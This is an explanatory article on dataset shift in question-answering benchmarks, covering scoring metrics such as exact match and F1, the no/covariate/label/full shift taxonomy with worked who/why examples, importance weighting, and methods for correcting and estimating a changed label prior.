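# No, Covariate, Label and Full Shift: Dataset Shift in Question-Answering Benchmarks

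## Question answering, datasets and distributions

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which it is later tested or used. A question-answering system trained only on Wikipedia may do badly on questions about medical abstracts or legal codes. A common scheme has four types: no shift, covariate shift (only the inputs differ), label shift, also called concept shift (only the correct outputs for a given input differ), and full shift (both differ). Many researchers call the third type "concept shift" and reserve "label shift" for a change in how common each output is overall.

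### Where the answer comes from

An example in a question-answering dataset usually has a question, a context and an answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar et al., 2016) opens with a typical one. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", the context is a paragraph on meteorology in which precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity".

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one. Every answer is therefore a span, an unbroken stretch of the passage, and answering by picking a span is called extractive reading comprehension. A passage of 100 words has 5,050 possible spans, so a system can still pick many wrong ones.

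Outside a benchmark, questions don't come with the paragraph that answers them. In open-domain question answering, the system gets only the question and a large collection of documents. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) describes the common two-stage design, in which a retriever selects a small number of passages from the collection and a reader finds the answer in them. The collection in that paper was English Wikipedia, split into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words, and a retriever usually passes 20 to 100 of these to the reader.

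Older retrievers such as BM25 match keywords, so they have trouble answering a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage that calls Sauron a villain. Karpukhin and colleagues trained one neural network to turn a question into a list of 768 numbers and another to do the same for a passage. Their retriever returns the passages whose lists have the largest dot product with the question's list, so "bad guy" can match "villain". They also cite results in which scores on SQuAD fell from above 80% to below 40% when the system had to find the passage itself.

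A third setting provides no documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, named it closed-book question answering. They took T5, a language model pretrained to fill in missing stretches of web text, trained it further on question-answer pairs, and gave it only the question, so any answer had to come from its parameters. They compare an open-domain system to a student in an open-book exam, and a closed-book system to one who has to memorise the material first. Larger models did better. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the score rose from 25.9% with 220 million parameters to 32.6% with 11 billion. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested one family of language models with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage greatly improved every model's accuracy, though the relative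 gain shrank as the models grew.

### Exact match, F1 and Acc@k

One example illustrates all three of the usual scores. It comes from *To Adapt or to Annotate* (Dua, Strubell and colleagues, 2023), a study of how open-domain systems handle unfamiliar domains. The question asks for the name of the president's office in the White House, and the dataset's reference answer is "oval".

Exact match scores a prediction 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Before comparing them, the scoring program lowercases both and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If the reference answer is "Oval", then "The Oval" counts as right, while "Oval Office", which is what most people would say, counts as wrong.

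F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, recall R is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For "Oval Office", one of the two predicted words is in the reference, so P = 1/2. The only reference word is in the prediction, so R = 1, and F1 = 2/3.

| Prediction (reference: "oval") | Exact match | F1 |
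|---|---|---|
| The Oval | 1 | 1.00 |
| Oval Office | 0 | 0.67 |
| The president works in the Oval Office | 0 | 0.33 |
| West Wing | 0 | 0.00 |

Where a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the best match. A dataset's F1 is the average over its questions.

Acc@k measures the retriever alone, as the share of questions for which the reference answer string appears in the top k passages. On Natural Questions, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever reached an Acc@5 of 65.2%, compared with 42.9% for BM25. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) describes the measure as an upper bound on how many questions an extractive reader can answer, but the bound can be loose. In the White House example, the retriever returned a passage about a tunnel between the Oval Office and the East Wing. Acc@100 counts this as a success because the passage contains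 "oval", although it leaves out whose office that is. Dua and colleagues sampled 50 cases per dataset in which the answer string was present and the reader still failed. In about 65% of them, the passage did not answer the question.

Exact match and F1 tend to err the other way, by rejecting good answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues marked one annotator's answers against the others', the answers scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the disagreement was over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers that exact match had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were wrong. Twenty were correct but worded differently, and another 20 were correct answers missing from the annotators' list. The remaining 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article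 behind them.

F1 penalizes wordy answers most. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the reference answer is "Sweden", and the prediction "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of 0.40 if the program counts all four words. On a benchmark about long conversations, the same model scored from 18.7% to 52.9% depending only on the prompt that asked for the answer.

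For this reason, much recent work has a second language model judge whether an answer is correct. *MUDDLE* (2026) does this and keeps exact match and F1 as secondary scores that anyone can reproduce. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared a language-model judge with exact match on 171,228 answers. The judge accepted every exact match, plus a further 32.0% of all answers that exact match had rejected. Dua and colleagues used F1, as did much of the older literature. Part of a drop in F1 from one dataset to another may come from a change in the length or style of the reference answers.

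### A dataset as a sample

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a larger population. Princeton University's *Statistical Learning*, a chapter of lecture notes, explains this with an imaginary survey of 200 of Princeton's 31,000 residents. Researchers use 160 of them to fit a formula that predicts weight from height, exercise and calories, then check it on the other 40. The error on those 40 estimates the error for the whole town, much as a poll estimates an election result. The formula can't be expected to hold for people in Timbuktu, or even for Princeton residents taller than seven feet.

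*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same idea to language model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and the model's score as an estimate of its score on all of them. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(s(1−s)/n). A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

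Reading-comprehension scores have a wider margin of error than the formula gives, because datasets such as SQuAD have several questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction for such clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading-comprehension benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34. A gap of two or three points between two datasets may therefore be due to chance.

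How a team collects questions also affects which population those questions represent. SQuAD's question writers could see the paragraph they were asking about, and their questions share many words with it. Karpukhin and colleagues think this is one reason BM25 beat their dense retriever on SQuAD, with an Acc@20 of 68.8% against 63.2%. On Natural Questions, where people typed their queries into a search engine, the dense retriever scored 78.4% and BM25 59.1%.

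Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that no true distribution exists and that researchers would often do better to think about finite populations. In one of their examples, a population of millions includes only three people with a very favourable financial profile, two of whom defaulted on a loan. The "true" probability of default for that profile would then be 2/3, but one or two more people could change the figure substantially, so no sensible bank would rely on it.

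The objection has some force in question answering, where most pairs of question and passage occur only once, so nobody can count how often each answer is right. "The distribution" of a dataset is shorthand for the distribution of a population that somebody chose. Choosing a broader population can remove a shift, since Wikipedia questions and medical questions are both unrepresentative samples of the population of all questions. The shorthand is still useful as long as the choice is explicit.

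### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

In reading comprehension, the input x is the question together with its passage, and the output y is the answer. The table below describes an invented population of only three questions and omits the passages. The shuttle question comes from Natural Questions. Roberts and colleagues noticed that its only reference answer was "florida", although Kennedy Space Center is also correct. Here we assume that annotators sometimes give one answer and sometimes the other.

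| Question (x) | Florida | Kennedy Space Center | gravity | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the US launch space shuttles from? | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Which state is Miami in? | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| What causes precipitation to fall? | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| p(y) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Each inner cell holds a joint probability, p(x,y), the chance that a random draw from the population is that question with that answer. The totals in the margins are marginal probabilities. Row totals give p(x), how common a question is regardless of its answer, and column totals give p(y), how common an answer is regardless of its question. "Florida" has a marginal probability of 0.50 because it is the answer to two different questions, and their joint probabilities add up to 0.50.

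The conditional probability p(y|x) is the chance of an answer once the question is fixed. To get it, divide a cell by its row total. For the shuttle question, "Florida" has a conditional probability of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Multiplying back gives the factorisation on which the four types of shift rest:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x)

In the table, 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. The first factor describes which questions people ask, and the second describes which answers are right for them. Either can change while the other stays the same. The shuttle question could become rarer with its answers still split 75 to 25, or it could stay as common while annotators start to prefer the name of the launch site. The table also factors in the other direction, as p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y). Among examples with the answer "Florida", the shuttle question has a probability of 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

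When the input includes a context passage c as well as the question q, p(y|x) becomes p(a|q,c), the conditional answer distribution. It gives the probability that each answer a is correct, given q and c.

### Source, target and support

The source is the data a model was trained on, and the target is the data it is tested on or applied to. Their joint distributions are p_s(x,y) and p_t(x,y). Dua and colleagues, for instance, used Wikipedia as their source domain, with questions from Natural Questions and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Their targets included questions on biomedical papers, news stories, Stack Overflow posts and Japanese statutes.

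The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with p(x) greater than zero. If the table above is the source, its support is three questions. Suppose that the target also contains "Who is the secretary of state for Northern Ireland?" That question has zero probability under the source, so dividing a cell by its row total means dividing zero by zero. p_s(y|x) is therefore undefined for that question and can't be compared with p_t(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that one standard correction, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target, works only if every target input had some chance of appearing in training.

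The support of the training distribution is hard to determine for real questions. Almost every test question is a string that does not appear in the training file, but it may well have had a nonzero probability of appearing there.

A benchmark score estimates how well a model does on data from the same distribution as the test set, and the estimate may not hold for other distributions. Anyone using the score to predict results on other questions or texts has to find out how they differ from the test set and whether the differences affect the model's performance.

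## The four kinds of dataset shift

Source and target can differ in either factor of p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x), in both or in neither, which gives four cases:

- No shift: p_s(x) = p_t(x) and p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x).
- Covariate shift: p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x) and p_s(y|x) = p_t(y|x).
- Label shift: p_s(x) = p_t(x) and p_s(y|x) ≠ p_t(y|x).
- Full shift: p_s(x) ≠ p_t(x) and p_s(y|x) ≠ p_t(y|x).

An equality has to hold for every input and every output, so one question with a changed answer turns no shift into label shift.

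The list is complete as long as both conditionals cover the same inputs. The joint distributions are identical exactly when both factors match, because each joint distribution is the product of its factors and each factor can be computed from the joint distribution. Any dataset shift therefore changes the first factor, the second or both.

The scheme cannot fully classify a target with inputs outside the source's support, such as the earlier question about Northern Ireland, because p_s(y|x) is undefined for those inputs. Such a target differs from the source in p(x), so the shift is either covariate or full, but the definitions don't determine which. Researchers who call it covariate shift are assuming that a single rule covers the old and the new inputs.

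### Who and why

A small invented dataset shows what each type does to a score. "Who" questions make up 80% of the source, and 90% of them want a short span, such as a name. "Why" questions make up the other 20%, and only 30% of them want a short span, while the rest want a longer explanation. The input x is the question word and the output y is the length of the answer. A fixed model answers every "who" question with a short span and every "why" question with a long one, and it scores a point whenever the length is right. On the source it gets

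0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.

The 30% rule for "why" questions stays the same in the targets below. The last column gives the score of a model that uses the target's rules to pick the more likely length for each question word.

| Target | Share of "who" questions | "Who" questions that want a short span | Fixed model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 80% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
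| Label shift | 80% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Full shift | 20% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Full shift changes more than label shift does, but it hurts the model less in this example. The rule for "who" questions changed, and these questions are also rare under full shift, so the model applies its outdated rule less often. If "who" questions had instead risen to 100%, full shift would have hurt more than label shift, leaving a score of 0.40. If they had risen to 100% and kept their old rule, the shift would have helped, raising the score to 0.90. A shift is named for the factor that changed, but the damage depends on how much that factor changed and for which inputs.

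The last column separates the loss caused by a harder target from the loss caused by an outdated rule. Under covariate shift the model loses 0.12, all of it because "why" questions are less predictable, and no other model that sees only the question word could do better. Under label shift it loses 0.40, of which 0.24 is due to the harder target and 0.16 to the outdated rule. Retraining could recover only the 0.16.

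### How the scheme took shape

The oldest of the names, covariate shift, comes from statistics, where a covariate is an input variable. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the inputs that researchers observe are distributed differently from those in the whole population. Shimodaira later recalled making up the term for the paper's title. When the statistician Shun-ichi Amari asked at a Tokyo workshop why it was called that, Shimodaira concluded that the name was not self-explanatory.

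Machine-learning researchers took up the subject seriously some years later. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) collected work on the problem and defined dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of training and test data. One of its examples is a spam filter that takes years to develop, by which time spam has changed. Amos Storkey's opening chapter distinguishes six cases: simple covariate shift, prior probability shift (a change in how common each output is), sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift and source component shift. The list mixes causes of a mismatch, such as sample selection bias, with descriptions of which factor differs, such as covariate shift.

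Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terminology in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found six other names for dataset shift in general, among them "changing environments" and "fracture points", and contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Most authors held p(y|x) fixed, but Chawla, a co-author of the 2012 paper, had earlier defined covariate shift with Cieslak as a change in p(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues adopted the majority's definition, moved selection bias to a list of causes, and called label shift "concept shift". They mentioned both shifts occurring together only "for completeness" and gave the combination no name. Their definitions also depend on whether the inputs cause the outputs or the outputs cause the inputs.

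Language researchers were slow to adopt the fourth case. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, lists covariate, label, concept and sub-population shift. Sub-population shift is a change in the proportions of the domains that make up a dataset, such as British and American English. The list has no category for a simultaneous change in both factors, and Michel uses "label shift" to mean prior probability shift. Michel also notes that the general definition of distributional shift is broad enough to include reversing every label in a yes/no task, even though the new task is the opposite of the original.

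The four-way scheme in its present form comes from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. They reviewed 449 papers with 619 experiments on generalisation in language processing and classified each experiment along five axes, one of which is the type of shift. They derived the types from p(x) and p(y|x) as above and added full shift to covariate and label shift. No shift describes the traditional way of testing a model, in which researchers split one dataset at random into training and test data. They also used two labels beyond these four, "multiple shifts" for experiments that compare more than two distributions and "assumed shift" for studies that assume a shift without checking it.

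Their classification is looser than the formulas suggest. They acknowledge in a footnote that a change of domain often changes p(y|x) as well as p(x), but they still classify such an experiment as covariate shift if the underlying task stays the same. A "covariate shift" entry in the review therefore reflects what the experimenters set out to study, and does not mean anyone verified that p(y|x) was unchanged.

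### Why covariate shift can leave a model untouched

The who/why model lost 0.12 to covariate shift, and retraining couldn't have recovered any of it. Storkey's chapter gives the general argument. Standard classifiers are conditional models, which estimate p(y|x) but not how common each x is. If that estimate is right for every input, a new mix of inputs doesn't require changing it.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of lecture slides on statistics, gives a short proof. It scores a model p_θ by its log loss, −log p_θ(y|x), which is large when the model gave the correct output a low probability. For one input x, the expected extra loss of p_θ compared with the true conditional p is

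E[log p(y|x) − log p_θ(y|x)] = KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Therefore no model has a lower expected loss than the true conditional on any input. The total loss is an average over inputs, with weights p_s(x) in the source and p_t(x) in the target, so a model that is best on every input is best under any weights.

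The proof does not guarantee a stable score, as the fall from 0.86 to 0.74 shows. It also assumes that the model has already learned the right conditional distribution, which requires enough data. If a learner sees only 20 source examples, four of them "why" questions, there is about an 8% chance that at least three of those four have short-span answers and the learner picks the wrong rule for "why". That mistake lowers the score by 0.08 on the source, where "why" questions are rare, and by 0.32 on the covariate-shifted target. The error comes from the small sample, and the shift makes its effect on the score four times as large.

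To show that covariate shift can hurt a classifier, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use an example that fails their own definition of covariate shift, which requires p(y|x) to stay the same. Two classes have inputs that cluster around −1.5 and 1.5 in training. In the test data, the second cluster has moved to 0.5 and the best boundary between the classes has moved with it, so the trained classifier's boundary is in the wrong place. But if p(y|x) stayed the same, the likelier class at each input would too, and the best boundary couldn't move. Since it does move, p(y|x) must have changed.

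### Importance weighting

Storkey's argument fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true p(y|x). For example, a model that can't see the question word has to give every question the same kind of answer. On the source, always answering with a short span scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and always answering with a long one scores 0.22. Training on the source therefore produces a model that always gives short spans. That model scores 0.42 on the covariate-shifted target, where always giving long spans would score 0.58.

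The remedy is to count each source example in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target. The importance weight is

w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x).

A "who" question gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a "why" question gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. Since p_s(x) × w(x) = p_t(x), a weighted average over the source equals a plain average over the target. The weighted source scores are 0.42 for short answers and 0.58 for long ones, so weighted training picks long answers, which score higher on the target. This method needs no labelled target examples, only the share of each kind of question in the target.

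Shimodaira applied the weights to the log-likelihood, so that training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

Σ w(x_i) log p_θ(y_i|x_i)

over the training examples. With a large enough sample, Shimodaira showed, the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x) is the best possible weight for a misspecified model. For a correct model, the best choice is to weight all examples equally, which amounts to ignoring the covariate shift.

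Weighting increases variance because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the result. With 1,000 source examples, 800 "who" and 200 "why", the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 308, so weighting in effect discards more than two thirds of the data. Kanamori and Shimodaira's chapter in the 2009 volume offers a criterion for balancing the bias from ignoring the shift against the extra variance from correcting for it.

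The formula also works only if p(y|x) stays the same. Under label shift, every weight is 1, so weighting changes nothing. Under the full shift in the table, the weights are again 0.25 and 4, and the weighted source data would give the fixed model an estimated score of 0.74, while its actual score is 0.64.

Researchers already disagreed in 2009 about whether weighting was worthwhile. One argument against it was that a correct model needs no weights, so researchers could simply use a model flexible enough to be correct. Masashi Sugiyama, one of the volume's editors, replied in its closing chapter that a very flexible model has a huge variance, so somebody still has to choose a model of the right complexity. Researchers usually do this by comparing candidates on held-out source data, but under covariate shift that comparison is biased for the candidates that are too simple. The question-blind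 model, for example, scores 0.78 on held-out source data and 0.42 on the target. Weighting the held-out data removes the bias.

Arthur Gretton, who had run experiments on the question, was less enthusiastic. With plenty of data and careful tuning, weighted and unweighted training performed fairly similarly, and weighting was not always better. The gains were larger when researchers deliberately chose a simpler model than the data could support, for instance because they wanted to interpret it or had few examples. Shimodaira's experience suggests that such cases are common. Shimodaira moved to molecular evolution, where models always turned out to be badly misspecified given the amount of DNA data.

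Shai Ben-David, another contributor, objected to the covariate shift assumption itself. In a realistic task, the same input almost never appears in both the training and test samples. Suppose that every training answer is short and every test answer is long. This is consistent with covariate shift, because one fixed rule could give short answers to all the training inputs and long answers to all the test inputs. Nothing learned from the training set would then help with the test set. Ben-David concluded that the assumption rules out almost nothing unless one limits how complicated the rule may be. In the who/why example the rule is very simple, since answer length depends on the question word alone, but nothing guarantees that real questions follow such a simple rule.

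### Whether full shift can be solved

Moreno-Torres and colleagues ranked concept shift as the hardest type that anyone had tackled. They wrote that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Ten years later, Hupkes and colleagues also called full shift the most extreme type, but argued that a model can handle it without retraining because an input's label does not necessarily change in the target.

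Taken literally, that reason is hard to reconcile with the definition, because if p(y|x) differs between source and target, at least one input must have a different distribution of answers. There are two ways to make sense of that reason.

First, source and target may share few inputs or none. Hupkes and colleagues' examples include extending a translation model to new language pairs and testing a model on a language it wasn't trained on. If the source contains no Finnish, a Finnish question cannot contradict what the model learned from it, and what the model learned about language in general may carry over. Under the strict definitions, though, this is the undefined case again, so it cannot be classified as either full shift or covariate shift.

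Second, the distribution of answers may change while the most probable answer stays the same. Suppose the share of "who" questions falls to 20%, and the share of those with a short span as the answer falls from 90% to 60%. Both factors have changed, but a short span is still the more probable answer. The fixed model scores 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.68, and retraining could not improve on that.

Neither reading helps when an answer really does reverse, as in the table, where most "who" questions now need a long answer. There the fixed model falls 0.04 short of the best possible score. If "who" questions had instead risen to 95% of the total, it would have fallen 0.19 short. When answers reverse, Moreno-Torres and colleagues' pessimism is reasonable as long as nobody has labelled any target examples, because unlabelled questions give information about p_t(x) but not about p_t(y|x).

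But the same is true of label shift, which they did not call impossible. Label shift is in one respect worse, since the change can't be detected from the unlabelled target questions, which look just like the source. Both types are hopeless when nothing limits the change. As Storkey argued in the closing chapter of the 2009 volume, the training data are of no use in the new setting without some idea of which shifts are possible. Storkey added that only the most foolhardy practitioner would rely on predictions without checking some of them in the target domain, so some labelled target examples will usually exist.

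A few labels help a lot in the who/why case. If 40 of 100 labelled "who" questions from the target have short-span answers, the standard error is about 4.9 points, just small enough to conclude that most "who" questions there have long answers. A real reading-comprehension model has to get far more than two probabilities right. For such a model, 100 labels can't replace what it learned from the source, and they can correct it only where the change follows a simple pattern.

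Another solution is to change the input. In an example from Hupkes and colleagues, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review, so a model that sees only the sentence faces contradictory labels. Naming the product in the input removes the contradiction. The label shift then becomes covariate shift, or no shift if each product is as common in the target as in the source. Researchers often convert full shift in a similar way, and with language models they can do so by stating the task in the prompt. If users in a new setting expect full-sentence answers to "who" questions, an instruction to answer in full sentences gives the model information that the question word doesn't. Moreno-Torres and colleagues were writing about classifiers with a fixed list of features and classes, which could not take such an instruction.

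## Two meanings of label shift

The four-way scheme follows Hupkes and colleagues in using "label shift" for a change in p(y|x) alone. In much of machine learning, the term instead means prior probability shift, one of Storkey's six cases, in which p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Some outputs become more common and others rarer, but each output still comes with the same kinds of input. The prior, p(y), is the probability of an output before the input is known.

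In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) describe a program trained in August to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the program finds pneumonia in 5% of patients. If the cause is an outbreak, more patients have infected lungs, but those lungs look the same on an X-ray as they did in August. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift. For Hupkes and colleagues, label shift would be something like doctors adopting a broader definition of pneumonia, so that the same X-ray counted as healthy in August and as pneumonia in January.

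### One study, two names

Dua and colleagues use different names for the same case in the two versions of their study. Their December 2022 preprint defines label shift as Hupkes and colleagues do and cites Storkey's chapter for the definition. None of Storkey's six cases matches that definition, and other authors use the term "label shift" for his prior probability shift.

The version published at the ACL conference in July 2023 keeps the formulas but changes the name from label shift to concept shift, and it cites an article by Widmer and Kubat on concept drift instead. The type of two target datasets, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and Quasar-T (trivia questions), changes from "Label" in 2022 to "Concept" in 2023, although the measurements behind the classification are the same.

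Both meanings are still in use. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, gives "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as synonyms for label shift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) also defines label shift with p(x|y) fixed. So does the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which uses "concept shift" only for a change in p(y|x). One of its examples is a model trained before 2023 that, when asked which team Messi plays for, ranks Paris Saint-Germain above Inter Miami. The survey's definitions make this concept shift, whereas Hupkes and colleagues would class it as label shift. Some language research follows Hupkes and colleagues, including *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* (2025).

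*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives a third definition, in which p(x) stays the same and p(y) changes. This can only happen if p(y|x) changes, so it is a special case of the first meaning.

Other authors avoid the term "label shift". Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, list concept shift, covariate shift and prior probability shift. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also uses "concept shift" for a change in p(y|x). When an author does write "label shift", the formula next to it usually shows which meaning is intended. If p(x|y) is fixed, the author means prior probability shift.

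### Prior probability shift is usually full shift

Suppose that short answers in the who/why example fall from 78% of the total to 42%, while p(x|y) stays fixed. In the source, "who" questions make up 0.72/0.78 = 92.3% of the questions with short answers and 0.08/0.22 = 36.4% of those with long ones. These two percentages carry over to the target, so

p_t(who) = 0.42 × 0.923 + 0.58 × 0.364 = 0.388 + 0.211 ≈ 0.60.

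Of that 0.60, 0.388 have short answers, so p_t(short|who) is about 0.65. The same calculation for "why" gives 0.032/0.401, or about 0.08. The table compares this target with the covariate-shifted one from the previous section.

| | Source | Prior probability shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Who", short answer | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| "Who", long answer | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| "Why", short answer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
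| "Why", long answer | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| p(who) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| p(short\|who) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| p(short\|why) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| p(short) | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Under prior probability shift both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed, which makes it full shift in the four-way scheme.

This holds for almost any numbers. Changing the prior multiplies the odds of a short answer by the same factor for every question, here about 0.20. The odds for "who" fall from 9 to 1.84 and those for "why" from 0.43 to 0.09. This changes every probability except 0 and 1. p(x) generally changes too, because it is a mixture of questions with short answers and questions with long ones, and their proportions have changed.

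There are two exceptions. If every question has only one possible answer length, p(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and can't change, so prior probability shift is also covariate shift. Many benchmark questions come close to this because they have one settled answer. If the question gives no information about the answer, p(x) can't change, so prior probability shift is also label shift in the sense of Hupkes and colleagues.

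Answer frequencies alone are not enough to identify the type of shift. In the last row of the table, short answers fall from 78% to 42% in both targets. A shift can also leave the frequencies unchanged. If the share of "who" questions with short answers fell from 90% to 85%, and the share for "why" questions rose from 30% to 50%, short answers would still make up 78% of the total.

The type of shift to expect depends partly on how the data were generated. Lipton and colleagues associate prior probability shift with tasks that predict a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, and covariate shift with tasks that predict an effect from its causes. Damke and Hüllermeier likewise say the choice between them depends mostly on the assumed causal direction.

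Question-answering data can start with a question, as when a person types into a search engine, or with an answer. For some of their generated training data, Dua and colleagues picked names and other entities from a collection of texts and blanked each one out of a sentence to make a question. Someone who builds data this way can change the mix of answers without changing how questions are made from each answer.

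The mix of entity types in the training answers affected performance. Dua and colleagues chose 50,000 such answers in four ways, trained a reader on each set, and tested it on BioASQ. The reader reached an F1 of 41.3 when the answers had the same mix of entity types as BioASQ's, and 33.5 when they were chosen at random. Spreading the answers evenly over the entity types, which requires no knowledge of BioASQ's answers, gave an F1 of 39.1.

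### Correcting for a new prior

A model trained on the source estimates p_s(y|x). Under prior probability shift, simple arithmetic converts this to p_t(y|x) without retraining. Bayes' theorem says that

p_s(x|y) = p_s(y|x) p_s(x) / p_s(y),

and the same holds for the target with t in place of s. Since p(x|y) is the same in both, the two right-hand sides are equal, which gives

p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) × p_t(y)/p_s(y) × p_s(x)/p_t(x).

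The last ratio is the same for every y, so there is no need to know it. It is enough to multiply each source probability by p_t(y)/p_s(y) and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p_t(y|x) ∝ p_s(y|x) p_t(y)/p_s(y).

In the example, the multipliers are 0.42/0.78 = 0.54 for short answers and 0.58/0.22 = 2.64 for long ones. For a "who" question, multiplying the original probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 by these gives 0.485 and 0.264. Dividing 0.485 by the sum of the two products gives 0.65, as in the table.

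In this case the correction improves the probabilities but doesn't change any predicted lengths. Short answers are still more likely for "who" questions and long answers for "why" questions, so the fixed model's score of 0.76 is the best possible. The correction starts to change predictions when short answers fall below about 28% of all answers, because "who" questions then become more likely to have long answers. If short answers fell to 10%, the fixed model would score 0.67 and the corrected one 0.90.

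The method requires every output in the target to have occurred in the source, since otherwise p_s(y) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Yes/no questions and broad answer types such as people, places and dates meet this requirement, but the answers themselves rarely do, because a new dataset contains many names and phrases that were never answers in the old one.

### Estimating the new prior without labels

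The correction needs p_t(y), but the target examples usually have no labels, and counting the model's own predictions gives a biased estimate. The fixed model predicts a short answer for every "who" question. These questions make up 60% of the target, but the true share of short answers is 42%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker solved this in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002) with expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing.

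1. Take the source prior as the first guess, 78% short.
2. Use the current guess to correct the model's probabilities for each target question.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target questions. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the first round the correction has no effect, because the guess equals the source prior. The model gives "who" questions a 0.9 chance of a short answer and "why" questions 0.3, so averaging over a target with 60% "who" questions gives a new guess of 66%. The following rounds give 57%, 52% and 48%, and the guesses settle at 42%. Each round makes the observed target questions more probable under the model, until that probability can't increase further.

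Lipton and colleagues' method, black-box shift estimation, uses only the model's predictions and not its probabilities.

1. Run the model on labelled source examples that it was not trained on, and record how often it predicts each output for each true output. The result is the confusion matrix. Here the model predicts "short" for 92.3% of the questions whose answers are short and for 36.4% of those whose answers are long.
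2. Run the model on the unlabelled target questions and count its predictions. It predicts "short" for 59.9% of them.
3. Find the share q of short answers that would produce this count: 0.599 = 0.923q + 0.364(1 − q), so q = 0.42.
4. Divide by the source prior to get the multipliers 0.54 and 2.64, and retrain the model with each source example weighted by the multiplier for its answer.

Step 3 is valid because the model's prediction depends only on the input. If p(x|y) stays the same, so does the rate at which the model confuses one output with another. The model may be inaccurate or overconfident, but it must predict "short" at different rates for the two kinds of question, or q drops out of the equation.

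After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used this estimator in 1966 to work out how common a disease was from the results of an imperfect test. Saerens and colleagues had already described it as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues added proofs that the estimate converges to the true value, bounds on its error and a test for whether the prior has changed.

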